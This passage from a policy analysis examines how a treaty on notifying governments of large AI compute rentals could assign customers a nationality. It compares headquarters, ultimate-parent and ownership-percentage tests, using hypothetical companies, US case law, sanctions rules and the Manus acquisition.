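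But identifying a company's owners can still leave unclear where it is headquartered. In H's case, the search would lead to the founder, who has a Chinese passport and a majority of the votes, but neither fact shows that H's managers work in Beijing. The founder lives in Singapore and may not even be a "person in" China, since the phrase appears to refer to location, not citizenship.

J is a harder case for the operator. A proper investigation would uncover H's stake in J and its powers there. This is clearly Chinese ownership, and arguably Chinese control, so the operator was right to look for it. J's own headquarters may nonetheless be in Kuala Lumpur, and its majority owner is Malaysian. The operator now knows a good deal about H's influence but may still not know whether the supplier needs a licence. It could refuse J to be safe, which would turn the due diligence into a stricter rule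 than the licence duty itself. (BIS has a separate rule based on ownership percentages, but it concerns affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, and in November 2025 BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put it on hold for a year.)

Neither the January rule nor the May guidance defines "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company", and BIS's summary of the November rule uses both terms without explaining them. Other areas of law define a headquarters, but their definitions can give different locations for the same company. Most people would say H is headquartered in Beijing, but two careful exporters could disagree about a company whose chief executive lives in Singapore, whose engineers work in Shenzhen and whose board meets by video.

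A notification treaty could handle J more easily than the US chip rules do. BIS has to classify J one way or the other because a supplier either needs a licence or doesn't. A treaty notice could give J's country as Malaysia and add that a company run from Beijing holds 49% and appoints the chief executive. The government that receives the notice could then decide for itself how much the 49% stake matters.

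### How to find an ultimate parent

The simplest way to find the ultimate parent is to follow the votes. An official checks whether another company has more than half of the customer's votes, then repeats the check for that company, and so on until no company has a majority. H has all of O's votes, and no company has a majority in H. The founder does have a majority in H, but a person is not a parent company, so the search ends with H.

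The official must count votes, not shares. The founder holds only 20% of H's shares, so an official who counted shares would miss a holding company such as P. But those shares carry enough votes that P would become H's parent as soon as the founder transferred them to it.

Group accounts offer a second method. A parent company normally has to publish consolidated accounts, which combine its own figures with those of its subsidiaries as if they were one business. Accountants therefore need a rule for deciding who is a subsidiary. Under the international accounting standards, which many countries use, a company controls another if three things are true:

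- It has power over the activities that most affect the other company's results.
- Its own returns rise or fall with those results.
- It can use its power to influence those returns.

A majority of votes usually establishes control, but accountants can find control without one. A shareholder with 48% of the votes may control a company if thousands of small investors hold the rest and never act together. Contracts can also give control. Many Chinese internet groups have a Cayman company that consolidates businesses in China whose shares it doesn't own, because contracts give it power over them and a right to their profits. Counting votes would miss these businesses. American accounting rules reach similar results differently, applying a majority-vote test to ordinary companies and a separate test to businesses controlled by other means.

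A company's accounts can save an official from having to trace its chain of ownership. International accounting standards require a company to name its parent and, if different, its ultimate controlling party, so O's accounts should name both H and the founder. The official would have to remember that the chip rules' test is based on the highest company, while the accounting standard requires the name of whoever is in ultimate control, which may be a person.

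However, companies publish accounts only once a year, often months late, so if a company changes hands in January, its latest accounts may show its old parent until the following spring. Many countries also let small private companies keep their accounts private or publish very little. An AI start-up could rent a lot of compute with investors' money while its latest accounts still show a business with six employees.

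The third method uses the Legal Entity Identifier, or LEI, a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide. Governments created the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which companies belonged to a failing bank's group. Anyone can search the records for free. Each record gives the company's legal address and its headquarters address. It can also identify the company's direct and ultimate parents, which the system defines by consolidated accounts.

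This is very close to what the US phrase requires. An official could look up O, follow the record to H, and see a legal address in the Cayman Islands and a headquarters address in Beijing. The search might take five minutes. But companies supply this information themselves, and the organisations that issue the codes can only check it against the documents available. If H also gave its Cayman address as its headquarters, the record would look normal.

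The larger problem is that only a few million entities have an LEI, a small fraction of the world's companies. Most got one because financial regulators require it for trading in securities or derivatives. A company doesn't need one to rent compute, and a new subsidiary with no investments may never have applied. Some records are also out of date because the company stopped renewing them.

A company with an LEI can give a reason instead of naming a parent. Some reasons mean that it has no parent to report, for example because individuals control it directly or because nobody is known to control it. A company can also report that its parent has no LEI, or that legal obstacles or a lack of consent prevent it from publishing the relationship. These exceptions make sense in a financial register that has to work under many countries' laws, but they also cover some of the customers whose ownership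 matters most for treaty notification.

A treaty could require an LEI for every rental above the threshold, which would cover the customer but not its parents. It could also refuse the exceptions based on secrecy, or accept them only if the customer discloses its parent privately to the host state. A company that spends millions on compute would hardly notice the fee for an LEI, but it might mind the disclosure much more.

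### Why O is easier to place than J or F

The three methods agree about O and come apart for the other customers:

| Customer | Majority of votes | Consolidated accounts | LEI parent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | H | H | H, if both have an LEI |
| J | the local partner | the partner, H or neither | follows the accounts, or gives an exception |
| F | no company | H, if H reports F honestly | probably an exception, or no record |

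H owns all of O, so no other shareholder could be O's parent. H must include O in its group accounts, and O must name H in its own. To hide the relationship, both companies would have to lie in documents that auditors, tax officials and investors read for other reasons. The test therefore gives the right answer about O with little effort, as long as the founder doesn't put a company such as P above H and the official agrees that H's headquarters is in Beijing. China would then receive a notice that would have gone only to Singapore under the incorporation test.

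J can escape because H holds just less than a majority. If votes determine the parent, the local partner is J's parent because it holds 51%, and J's ultimate parent is that partner or whichever company owns it. H gives up very little, since it could still choose the chief executive and block any budget it disliked.

Consolidated accounts reflect J's real situation more closely but may not settle who its parent is. If H's powers let it direct J's main activities, H should consolidate J, and J's ultimate parent is in Beijing. If H can only block decisions, the partner may be the parent. If the two must agree on everything important, they control J jointly and neither consolidates it. J would then have no parent, and its nationality would depend on its own headquarters, presumably in Malaysia. Which case applies depends on the shareholders' agreement, which H's lawyers helped to write.

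F escapes for a different reason. Its only registered owner is an individual, so an official who traces the voting rights finds no parent company and stops. F can claim to be an Indonesian company with an Indonesian owner, which is true according to the share register. If it has an office in Jakarta, that office may even count as its headquarters.

The accounting definition would probably identify H as F's parent, since H pays for F, decides what it does and gets the benefit. But an official would have to find this in H's accounts, because F's own accounts would presumably name the nominee. An official who starts with F has no reason to open H's accounts, and H could leave F out of them anyway. BIS's "to or for" wording would also cover F's rental, but only once the supplier knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the compute is for H.

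## Deciding where a headquarters is, and what happens when it moves

The US chip rules depend on where a company is headquartered but don't define the word. Other areas of law do, usually because a company stood to gain from having its head office in a particular place and somebody objected. Most of these definitions place the headquarters where the people who run the company are. They differ in how much weight they give the company's own paperwork, and in how they treat a company whose managers take orders from somewhere else.

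### Where the managers direct the company

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. An investor that counts as American can avoid the review, so the committee needs a way to tell where an investor is run from. In 2020 the Treasury added a rule defining a company's "principal place of business" as the primary location where its management "directs, controls, or coordinates" its activities (reproduced in FindLaw's *Principal place of business*). For an investment fund, it is where the general partner, or someone acting for it, does this.

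The definition also covers companies that tell different governments different things. Suppose an investor tells the committee that it is run from New York, but its latest filing with a Hong Kong regulator lists a head office in Hong Kong. The committee treats Hong Kong as the principal place of business unless the investor can show that it has moved to the United States since that filing.

The US Supreme Court had already chosen a very similar definition in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). Two Californians had sued the car rental company Hertz over wages in a California state court, and Hertz wanted to move the case to a federal court, which can hear disputes between citizens of different states. For this purpose, a company is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. Congress added the principal place of business test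 in 1958, partly because companies had been incorporating in whichever state got them the court they preferred.

The lower courts had decided that Hertz was Californian because it did more business in California than in any other state. Hertz had 273 of its 1,606 rental locations there and about a fifth of its full-time staff. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this method, which would make nearly every national retailer Californian because so many people live there. It held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", where its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. This is normally the headquarters, but an office that directors visit only for board meetings doesn't qualify.

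Locating a headquarters by volume of business would work just as badly for compute customers. An AI company with most of its subscribers in the United States would count as American even if it made every decision about its models in Beijing.

Under the Hertz test, a judge decides where a company's headquarters is, and the party relying on that location has to prove it. Hertz itself argued that a company's annual filing with the US securities regulator, which lists its "principal executive offices", should be enough proof. The court disagreed because companies could too easily manipulate the address. It said that if the supposed nerve center turns out to be a mail drop or "a bare office with a computer", judges should look for the place where somebody actually runs the company.

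A treaty could combine the two American rules. Old filings that contradict a customer's new claim about its headquarters would be good evidence against the claim, because the customer made them before it was considering this rental. Filings that support the claim would be only weak evidence for it, since otherwise H could give its Cayman address on every form for years and then cite its consistency.

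But the committee's rule about filings would need some changes. It applies only when the investor seems to be run from the United States, and it requires only one filing that names a head office elsewhere. If a company's latest filings in Singapore and Japan name different head offices, the committee can treat the company as foreign, but Malaysia would still not know which country to notify.

### Effective management in tax treaties

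Tax treaties have a problem closer to Malaysia's, because two states may each claim the same company as a tax resident. Until 2017, the OECD's model treaty, which many countries use as a template, treated such a company as resident only in the state where it had its "place of effective management". The OECD's commentary explained this as the place where people in substance make the key management and commercial decisions for the whole business. Many treaties still use this rule.

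Tax officials look at where the board usually meets, where the chief executive and other senior managers usually work, and where the company keeps its accounts. They are supposed to go by where people actually make the decisions. If a board flies to Singapore four times a year to sign off on decisions that managers in Beijing have already made, those meetings should count for little.

In 2017 the OECD changed its model tax treaty so that the two tax authorities try to agree on one state case by case, considering effective management, the place of incorporation and anything else relevant. If they can't agree, the company may lose the tax relief that the treaty would have given it, so it has a strong reason to supply evidence. A notification treaty could similarly require notices to go to both states until they agree on one. Most customers would presumably dislike this enough to help the states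 reach agreement.

Case-by-case negotiation would be slow, and a notice is most useful before a training run ends, so negotiation would be better for resolving disputes than as the ordinary method. The host state could make a first decision from the operator's documents and send the notice, and the two possible home states could dispute that decision afterwards.

### Jetstar Hong Kong

Jetstar Hong Kong was a planned low-cost airline whose shareholders included the Australian airline Qantas and the Hong Kong conglomerate Shun Tak. Hong Kong's Basic Law allows the city to license airlines that are incorporated and have their principal place of business there. Four competing airlines, including Cathay Pacific, objected to Jetstar Hong Kong's application. In June 2015, the Air Transport Licensing Authority refused the licence because it found that the company's principal place of business was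 not in Hong Kong.

The Air Transport Licensing Authority had to choose its own test. *ATLA's response to statement by Jetstar Hong Kong Airways Limited* (2015) explains that the Basic Law doesn't define the phrase, so the authority looked at how other jurisdictions interpret it. According to ch-aviation's *Jetstar Hong Kong loses bid for air services licence*, the authority required an airline to have independent management in Hong Kong, free from decisions made elsewhere and from control by senior managers, shareholders or related companies in another place.

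This is much stricter than the Hertz test. An airline could have its chief executive and all its senior staff in Hong Kong and still fail because they followed instructions from a shareholder in Australia. The authority was really asking about control, even though the law spoke of a place. (Many states also have separate rules about who may own an airline.)

FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, criticised both the decision and the Basic Law's loose wording. When Jetstar Hong Kong itself complained, the authority replied that it applied the same requirement to existing licence holders. That answers the charge of unequal treatment, but not the criticism of the wording, from which an applicant could hardly have known in advance how much independence it needed.

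The procedure would also be hard to copy. The inquiry held three days of hearings in January and February, and the 150-page decision came out more than four months after the last hearing. Competitors had a commercial reason to present evidence against the airline, but nobody would have a similar reason to contest an entry in a confidential notice about rented chips.

The authority also had an easier question than Malaysia would. It had to decide only whether the airline's headquarters was in Hong Kong. Once it decided that it wasn't, it could refuse the licence without finding out whether the airline was really run from Australia or somewhere else.

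### Where H is headquartered

H's managers work in Beijing, and its founder lives in Singapore with 60% of the votes. The definitions don't all place H in the same country:

| Definition | What decides it | Answer for H |
|---|---|---|
| US investment rules | where management mainly directs the company | China |
| Hertz | where senior officers direct, control and coordinate | China, unless the founder runs H from Singapore |
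| Tax treaties | where people in substance make the key decisions | China or Singapore |
| Jetstar Hong Kong | local managers free from outside control | perhaps neither |

Where H is headquartered depends largely on the founder's role. If the founder only votes at shareholder meetings and leaves the business to the managers, H is run from Beijing. If the founder is also chief executive and decides by video call which models to train and how much to spend on them, a judge using the Hertz test could reasonably choose Singapore. An official would need to find out who approves large contracts and where those people normally work, not just where the founder lives.

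The test for tax treaties gives more weight to the biggest decisions. Suppose the Beijing managers run daily operations, but the founder approves any purchase above $50 million. Those approvals may be few, but they would include the compute contracts a treaty is most likely to cover. China and Singapore could each make a reasonable case that the headquarters is in their country.

The oddest result comes from the Jetstar test, which could leave H without a headquarters. H's managers in Beijing may not be independent, because a shareholder in Singapore can replace the board. Singapore doesn't qualify either if H has no managers there. A treaty that copied this test would need a second rule for companies that fail it everywhere.

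The Hertz definition is probably the best of the four for H. It is based on the people who run the company, and it usually gives one answer that an official can reach without reading every shareholders' agreement. The founder's votes still matter, but a test of control can account for them better than stretching the definition of headquarters would.

### Companies with several head offices

Some companies are run from more than one place. Hertz's leaders worked in Park Ridge, New Jersey, but the company did some of its central administrative work in Oklahoma City. The US Supreme Court had little difficulty with this, because Hertz's evidence suggested that its leaders directed the company from New Jersey. An office that handles payroll and accounting is not the headquarters just because it employs more people than the executive offices.

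A harder case would be an AI company that declares head offices in Beijing, Singapore and California. The chief executive works in Singapore, the head of research in Beijing and the finance director in California, and they meet online every morning. The Supreme Court accepted that a company's officers might divide their work between locations and communicate over the internet, but it thought courts could still look for the centre of overall direction. For this company, that is probably Singapore if the chief executive has the last word. If the three decide together, choosing any one location is close to arbitrary.

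Company websites are little help, because a firm may call an office a "global headquarters" to please customers or a local government. A treaty could let the notice list all the declared head offices and mark one as the main office. When the host state can't tell which office is the main one, the treaty could require a notice to each country but count the compute under only one. Several governments would then learn about the company's rental, but only in countries where it had declared a head office.

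### Manus between China, Singapore and the United States

The AI company Manus makes an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research for a user. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus launched in March 2025. That summer, the company rebranded Manus as a Singapore business and laid off staff in China.

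Manus changed much more than its registration when it moved to Singapore. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes how the company relocated its headquarters, cut its workforce in China and turned to overseas markets. Its founders also went to Singapore. However, its Chinese team had already developed much of the technology in China.

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the purchase on 8 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). In March, media reported that China had stopped two co-founders from leaving the country (The Peninsula, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026). On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw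 from it. By then, the deal had closed and Meta had integrated Manus's operations (O'Melveny, *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus*, 2026).

The agency's one-line public statement gave no detailed reasons. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that the authorities put substance over form and considered Manus still Chinese because its technology, founding team and engineering skills came from China, wherever its head office was. This reading is plausible, but it concerns China's power to review investments. China might not use the same definition in a treaty on compute, especially if it also made other countries' former companies Chinese or Chinese companies foreign.

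Meta undid the deal. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought Manus back for $2 billion, and the founders took charge again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) also mentions an earlier report that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong stock market listing. The listing process won't start before 2027.

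Manus was still in Singapore in early December. Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), a column that relies partly on unnamed insiders, reports that the company has a little over 100 staff there and has also stayed in Japan and San Francisco. China has lifted the travel limits on the founders. But the company is preparing a product for the Chinese market, and it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, on the day it announced the new funding, according to 凤凰网's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，北京放出17个新岗位* (2026).

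Under the Hertz definition, Manus and its ultimate parent would have had roughly these headquarters:

| Period | Manus | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| March to summer 2025 | China | China |
| Summer to late December 2025 | Singapore | probably Singapore |
| Late December 2025 to the buyback in summer 2026 | Singapore | United States |
| Since the buyback | probably Singapore | probably Singapore |

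Under a treaty that used both columns, the list of governments to notify would have changed three times in about 18 months. A year-long rental could have begun under one list and ended under another. The treaty therefore needs to set a date for the test, such as the day the customer signs the contract, and require an update if the headquarters or ultimate parent changes before the rental ends.

The travel ban shows another weakness in the Hertz definition. If the founders had continued to run Manus by video while they couldn't leave China, its senior officers would have been directing it from there, and an official applying the definition literally might have decided that its headquarters had moved back to China. A government shouldn't be able to change a company's nationality by stopping its chief executive from leaving the country. The treaty could prevent this by basing the headquarters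 test on where officers normally work and excluding any stay they did not choose.

### What a move costs

Registering a new company in Singapore takes a few forms and a fee. Moving a headquarters there means relocating managers and their families, finding offices and replacing the people who won't come. Manus also gave up its operations in China and is now rebuilding part of them. Some countries tax a departing company on the rise in value of its assets, even if it hasn't sold them. Because moving a headquarters is so difficult and expensive, few companies would do it just to change the country on a notice, and this is the main advantage of the headquarters test over the incorporation test.

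The costs depend on how many people have to move, though. H might have 20 executives in Beijing and 3,000 engineers elsewhere in China. The Hertz definition places the headquarters where the executives work, so H could move it by renting one office floor and 20 apartments in Singapore. That is expensive for a start-up but trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. Zhou's account of substance would still place H in China because of its engineers and technology, but applying it would require the kind of weighing that the Supreme Court rejected in Hertz.

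If the 20 executives really live and work in Singapore, H has not evaded the test, whatever its motives. Singapore can now summon them, inspect their office and order them to stop a training run, so a treaty that notifies the state best able to supervise a company should notify Singapore. If H instead kept only a nominal office there while people in Beijing made the decisions on a weekly call, that would be an attempt at evasion, but under the Hertz definition its headquarters would still be in Beijing.

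A company's old home state may keep some power over it after a real move, as China did over Manus through the company's founders and Chinese investment rules. That gives other governments a reason to ask about the earlier headquarters. It is a weaker reason to keep treating Manus as Chinese, because governments can also put pressure on foreign people and businesses in many countries.

### Whether to look back at an earlier headquarters

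A look-back rule would make an earlier headquarters count for some time after a move. Suppose H's executives go from Beijing to Singapore in March, sign a six-month rental in April and return in October. Without a look-back, the April notice would go only to Singapore, but a one-year look-back would send it to China too. To avoid notifying China, H's executives would have to stay in Singapore for a year before signing.

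The American investment rules contain a look-back with no fixed length. An earlier filing that names a foreign head office counts until the company shows that it has moved to the United States. This is fairer to a company that has really moved, since it can prove the move with leases, employment records and evidence of where its executives work. But the rule wouldn't stop H's seven-month stay in Singapore, because H could prove that the move was real while it lasted.

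A treaty could use both rules. The old headquarters would count until the customer had proved the move and a year had passed since the date of the move. The one-year period is a judgment, not taken from any existing treaty. It is longer than most single training runs are likely to take, and it would make a temporary move slow as well as expensive. A five-year period would deter a few more companies, but Beijing would also receive notices about a company like Manus until the summer of 2030, long after its managers had left.

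Such notices could harm some founders who left a country because they feared its government. Under a look-back, that government would learn how much compute they rent and where. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring that the notice go only to the new home state, with an added line such as "headquarters in Beijing until July 2025". If the treaty has a common body, that body could receive the same line. The old home state would learn about the rental only if it could show why it still needed to know.

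The look-back should probably cover the customer's own headquarters but not its former parents. Otherwise Malaysia would have to tell Washington about Manus's rentals for a year after Meta sold it, even though Meta no longer had any say in what Manus ran on the chips. A former parent that kept a veto or the right to appoint managers would be named because of the power it still has.

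## Ownership percentages

Under an ownership test, a company belongs to a state whose persons hold at least a set share of it. The test avoids the argument about whether H is run from Beijing or Singapore, because an official only has to add up shareholdings and compare the total with a number in the treaty. But the drafters must first choose that number, decide whether to combine the shares of different holders from the same country, and decide how to count shares held through other companies. Depending on those choices, J can count as 49% Chinese, 19.6% Chinese or not Chinese at all, even though the share registers are the same.

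### How the arithmetic works

With a threshold above 50%, a company can belong to at most one country, and it may belong to none. Chinese citizens hold 40% of H's shares, and funds from perhaps half a dozen other countries hold the remaining 60%, so possibly no country has a majority. A lower threshold leaves fewer companies without a country but gives some companies several. A company can belong to up to four countries at 25% and up to ten at 10%, and Malaysia would have to notify all of them.

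H's 40% consists of the founder's 20% and the staff's 20%. If each holder counts separately, no Chinese person reaches a 25% threshold. Adding the holdings together treats the founder and the staff as a bloc, but they may not act as one, since engineers with a few shares each don't meet to decide what O should train. Still, a treaty that didn't add holdings would be very easy to avoid, because a shareholder with 40% could give half of it to a sibling.

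The total also depends on how the treaty defines a Chinese shareholder. A definition based on residence would exclude the founder, who lives in Singapore, and put H's Chinese ownership at 20%. The figures below use citizenship and assume that the staff in China are Chinese citizens.

The simplest way to count shares held through other companies is to multiply down the chain:

$$s=\sum_{\text{chains}}p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

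Here $p_1$ is the Chinese share of the first company in a chain, and each later $p$ is one company's share of the next. If several chains lead to the same customer, the official adds the results. Only one chain leads to J, so the result is 0.40 × 0.49, or 19.6%.

Under the other method, tracing, the official first checks whether H meets the threshold. If it does, all of H's holdings count as Chinese, and otherwise none do.

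| Company | Multiplication | Tracing, 25% threshold | Tracing, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| O | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| J | 19.6% | 49% | 0% |
| F | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(F is at zero throughout because its registered owner is an Indonesian nominee.)

Multiplication is a good measure of who gets the profits. If J pays out $100 and H passes on its share, Chinese shareholders receive $19.60. But multiplication is a poor measure of power, because whoever directs H can cast all of H's votes in J, even if H has foreign shareholders. A treaty meant to show who can direct the chips should therefore use tracing, even though the result can change abruptly. With a 50% threshold, J would jump from 0% to 49% Chinese if one fund sold a tenth of H to a buyer in Shanghai.

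Counting votes changes the result again. The founder has 60% of the votes in H. If the staff's shares carry as many votes each as the funds' shares, the staff have another 10%, which makes H 70% Chinese by votes. H then meets even a 50% threshold, and tracing makes O 100% Chinese and J 49%. Counting only shares would miss this, so a treaty should count shares and votes separately and use the higher percentage.

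### The 50 percent rule in US sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs financial sanctions, has the most developed percentage test. When OFAC blocks a person or company, Americans must freeze its property and stop dealing with it. The 50 percent rule automatically extends these restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by blocked persons, even if the company itself is not on any list. The rule therefore covers a 50–50 joint venture with one blocked owner, but it would not cover J if H were blocked, because H owns only 49%.

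OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* explains the tracing method with worked examples. In one, a blocked person owns half of company A, which owns half of company B, and B is blocked. In another, the blocked person owns a quarter of A and a quarter of B, which each own half of company C, and C is not blocked. Multiplying the percentages gives the blocked person 25% of the last company in both cases. The results differ because OFAC counts a 50% holding in full at the next layer and disregards a 25% holding.

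This method can also miss a very large interest. Suppose a blocked person owns 49.9% of a company directly, and 49.9% of a second company that owns the other 50.1%. Multiplying the indirect shares and adding the direct one gives that person about 75% of the first company. Under the logic of OFAC's examples, only the direct 49.9% counts, so the first company is not blocked. A treaty that traces shares could guard against this by also calculating ownership by multiplication and using the higher figure.

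OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) adds together the stakes of different blocked persons, reversing what the office had said about its Russia sanctions (Crowell & Moring, *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*, 2014). Two blocked persons with 25% each have since been enough to block a company, even if OFAC sanctioned them under different programmes. Combining stakes suits a freeze, where it makes no difference which blocked person is behind a company, but a notification treaty would need a separate total for each country.

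The rule covers ownership but not control. If H were blocked, J could still trade even though H appoints J's chief executive. OFAC advises caution with companies like J because it can still list them by name if it finds that a blocked person controls them. The treaty's equivalent might be a procedure for a government to show that a customer belongs to a particular country even when the ownership percentages don't indicate it.

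### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS adopted a similar percentage test, the Affiliates Rule, for its own lists of restricted companies. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Before then, a listing covered the named company and any part of it that was not legally distinct, such as a branch. The rule extended listings to any foreign company in which listed companies, alone or together, directly or indirectly owned at least 50%.

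The US government suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade deal in which China put off new export controls on rare earths (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, the older "legally distinct" standard applies (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

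The Affiliates Rule covers a company if its owner is on one of the rule's lists, whatever the owner's nationality. It would cover a company whose German owner is on a list, but not one whose Chinese owner isn't. A treaty therefore couldn't use the rule to decide a company's nationality.

Two details in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for Applying 50 Percent Ownership Rule to Entity List Entries* would still be useful to drafters. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of the buyer, but not how much, must find out or get a licence. A treaty could likewise require a notice whenever H has a stake in a customer and the customer won't reveal how large the stake is. When a buyer's owners face different restrictions, the guidelines apply the strictest set. The simplest counterpart in a treaty would be a notice to each owner's country.

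### Ownership traced from a place of business

A percentage test needs a starting point. OFAC and BIS start from lists of names, but a treaty on nationality has no such list. An official who finds that H owns O must then determine the nationality of H, then of H's shareholders, and so on until the chain ends in individual people. Funds own most of H, so those people could be thousands of pension savers.

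The US rules on outbound investment avoid most of this search. They require American investors to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, and they prohibit others. The definition in force, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Person of a country of concern* (2024), joins ownership with place of business:

- It starts with companies that are incorporated or headquartered in China, or have their principal place of business there, and with the Chinese government.
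- It adds Chinese citizens and permanent residents, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents.
- It then covers any company in which these persons together hold at least 50% of the votes, the board's voting power or the equity, and any company in which such a company holds 50% in turn.

H counts as Chinese from the start because its headquarters is in Beijing, so there is no need to trace the investors in its funds. O counts as Chinese because H owns all of it. A test based only on shares, with the same 50% threshold, put O's Chinese ownership at zero. H would still count as Chinese if its managers moved to Singapore, because its founder is a Chinese citizen with 60% of the votes. J, in which H holds 49%, still doesn't count as Chinese unless H also has half the voting power on J's board.

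Congress gave the programme a new legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The Act's definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, also combines place and ownership. It covers companies that are incorporated or have a principal place of business in a listed country, and companies at least 50% owned by those companies, the country's government or members of its political leadership. The ownership clause doesn't mention ordinary citizens. The founder's votes would matter only under a separate clause on "direction or control".

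Under the current programme, a parent company can count as Chinese, whoever owns it, if at least half of its revenue, profit or spending comes from Chinese companies it is tied to. The Act also replaces this test with a 50% ownership rule, but Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) finds it unclear whether the change will make much practical difference.

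In October 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury proposed detailed rules under the Act in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The most important changes for a case like J concern tests other than ownership percentage. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the proposal would cover any company whose management a Chinese citizen, company or government body can direct, by votes, contract or otherwise. H's right to appoint J's chief executive might then matter more than its 49% stake.

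The proposal would also extend "principal place of business" to the place of a company's main activities, wherever its formal headquarters is. Rhodium Group thinks this is a response to the Manus case, because the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American venture fund's investment in Manus after the company moved to Singapore. This broader definition is close to the method the Supreme Court rejected in *Hertz*, but it does less harm when the only question is whether a company is Chinese.

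The current definition will remain in force for some months. *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for final rules.

The outbound programme is also a notification system, although investors send the notices to their own government. The U.S. Department of the Treasury received about 100 notices in roughly 21 months, from venture capital firms, banks and individual investors, among others. So a broad definition with a 50% line hasn't overwhelmed officials with notices. But the count is a poor guide to how many notices a compute treaty would produce, because it depends on how many Americans want to invest in Chinese AI and chip companies. The Treasury was also looking at investments that nobody had reported.

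### Lower thresholds

Other American rules use thresholds well below 50%. A 2024 law required ByteDance, the Chinese group behind TikTok, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. Under that law, an app's owner counts as controlled by a foreign adversary if persons based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together hold at least 20% of the company, directly or indirectly. In the rules on foreign investment in American businesses, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial interest* sets the threshold at 25% of the votes. For telecommunications equipment, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms and definitions* count a company as "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the direction of" another that holds just 10% of it.

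| Rule | Whose holdings count | Threshold | Adds holders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | blocked persons | 50% | yes |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | listed companies | 50% | yes |
| Outbound investment, in force | Chinese persons and companies | 50% of votes, board power or equity | yes |
| COINS Act | companies based in listed countries, their governments and leaders | 50% | yes |
| TikTok law | persons based in adversary countries | 20% | yes |
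| Telecommunications equipment | any other company | 10% | not stated |

Ownership thresholds differ because the laws that set them have different purposes. OFAC's 50% rule freezes a company's property, so including too many companies would do a lot of damage. The TikTok law's 20% threshold targets influence over an app, which a shareholder can have without a majority. A mistaken notice about compute does less harm than a wrongful freeze, so a treaty can use a threshold nearer to 20% than 50%.

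If the treaty started from headquarters, as the outbound rules do, and set the ownership threshold at 25%, it would cover H, O and J. It would also cover a Malaysian start-up that had sold a quarter of its shares to a Chinese investor who has no say in what the start-up trains. The notice could state the percentage so that the receiving government wouldn't mistake a minority investment for a subsidiary.

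### ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

H's ownership is not unusual for a large Chinese technology group. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told a US House committee in March 2023 that global institutional investors owned around 60% of ByteDance, its founder 20% and its employees around the world another 20%. On those figures, Chinese citizens could hold at most about 40%, unless some of the institutions were also Chinese. Under a definition with a 50% threshold and no headquarters test, neither ByteDance nor any of its subsidiaries would count as Chinese.

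The 20% threshold in the TikTok law might have led to a different answer, but it would have left room for dispute about how many employees were in China and where the founder lived. Congress avoided that dispute by naming ByteDance in the law, but a treaty can't name every customer in advance.

Tencent, which is listed in Hong Kong, is a harder case for a pure ownership test. Its largest shareholder is Prosus, an Amsterdam investment company controlled by South Africa's Naspers. At the end of 2024, Prosus held a little under a quarter of Tencent and co-founder Ma Huateng held about 8%. Stock-market investors held much of the rest. With a 20% threshold, the first nationality an official could establish for Tencent would be Dutch. Chinese investors may well have held 20% between them too, but to prove it the official would have to identify the owners of shares held through many brokers' accounts.

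Prosus held nearly 29% of Tencent in mid-2022 and has been selling those shares to buy back its own. Under a 25% threshold, Tencent would have been Dutch in 2022 and stopped being Dutch by the end of 2024, with the same managers in Shenzhen throughout. Alibaba, which few people ever thought of as Japanese, would have been Japanese in 2014, when Japan's SoftBank held about a third of its shares, and would have lost that nationality as SoftBank sold most of them over the next decade.

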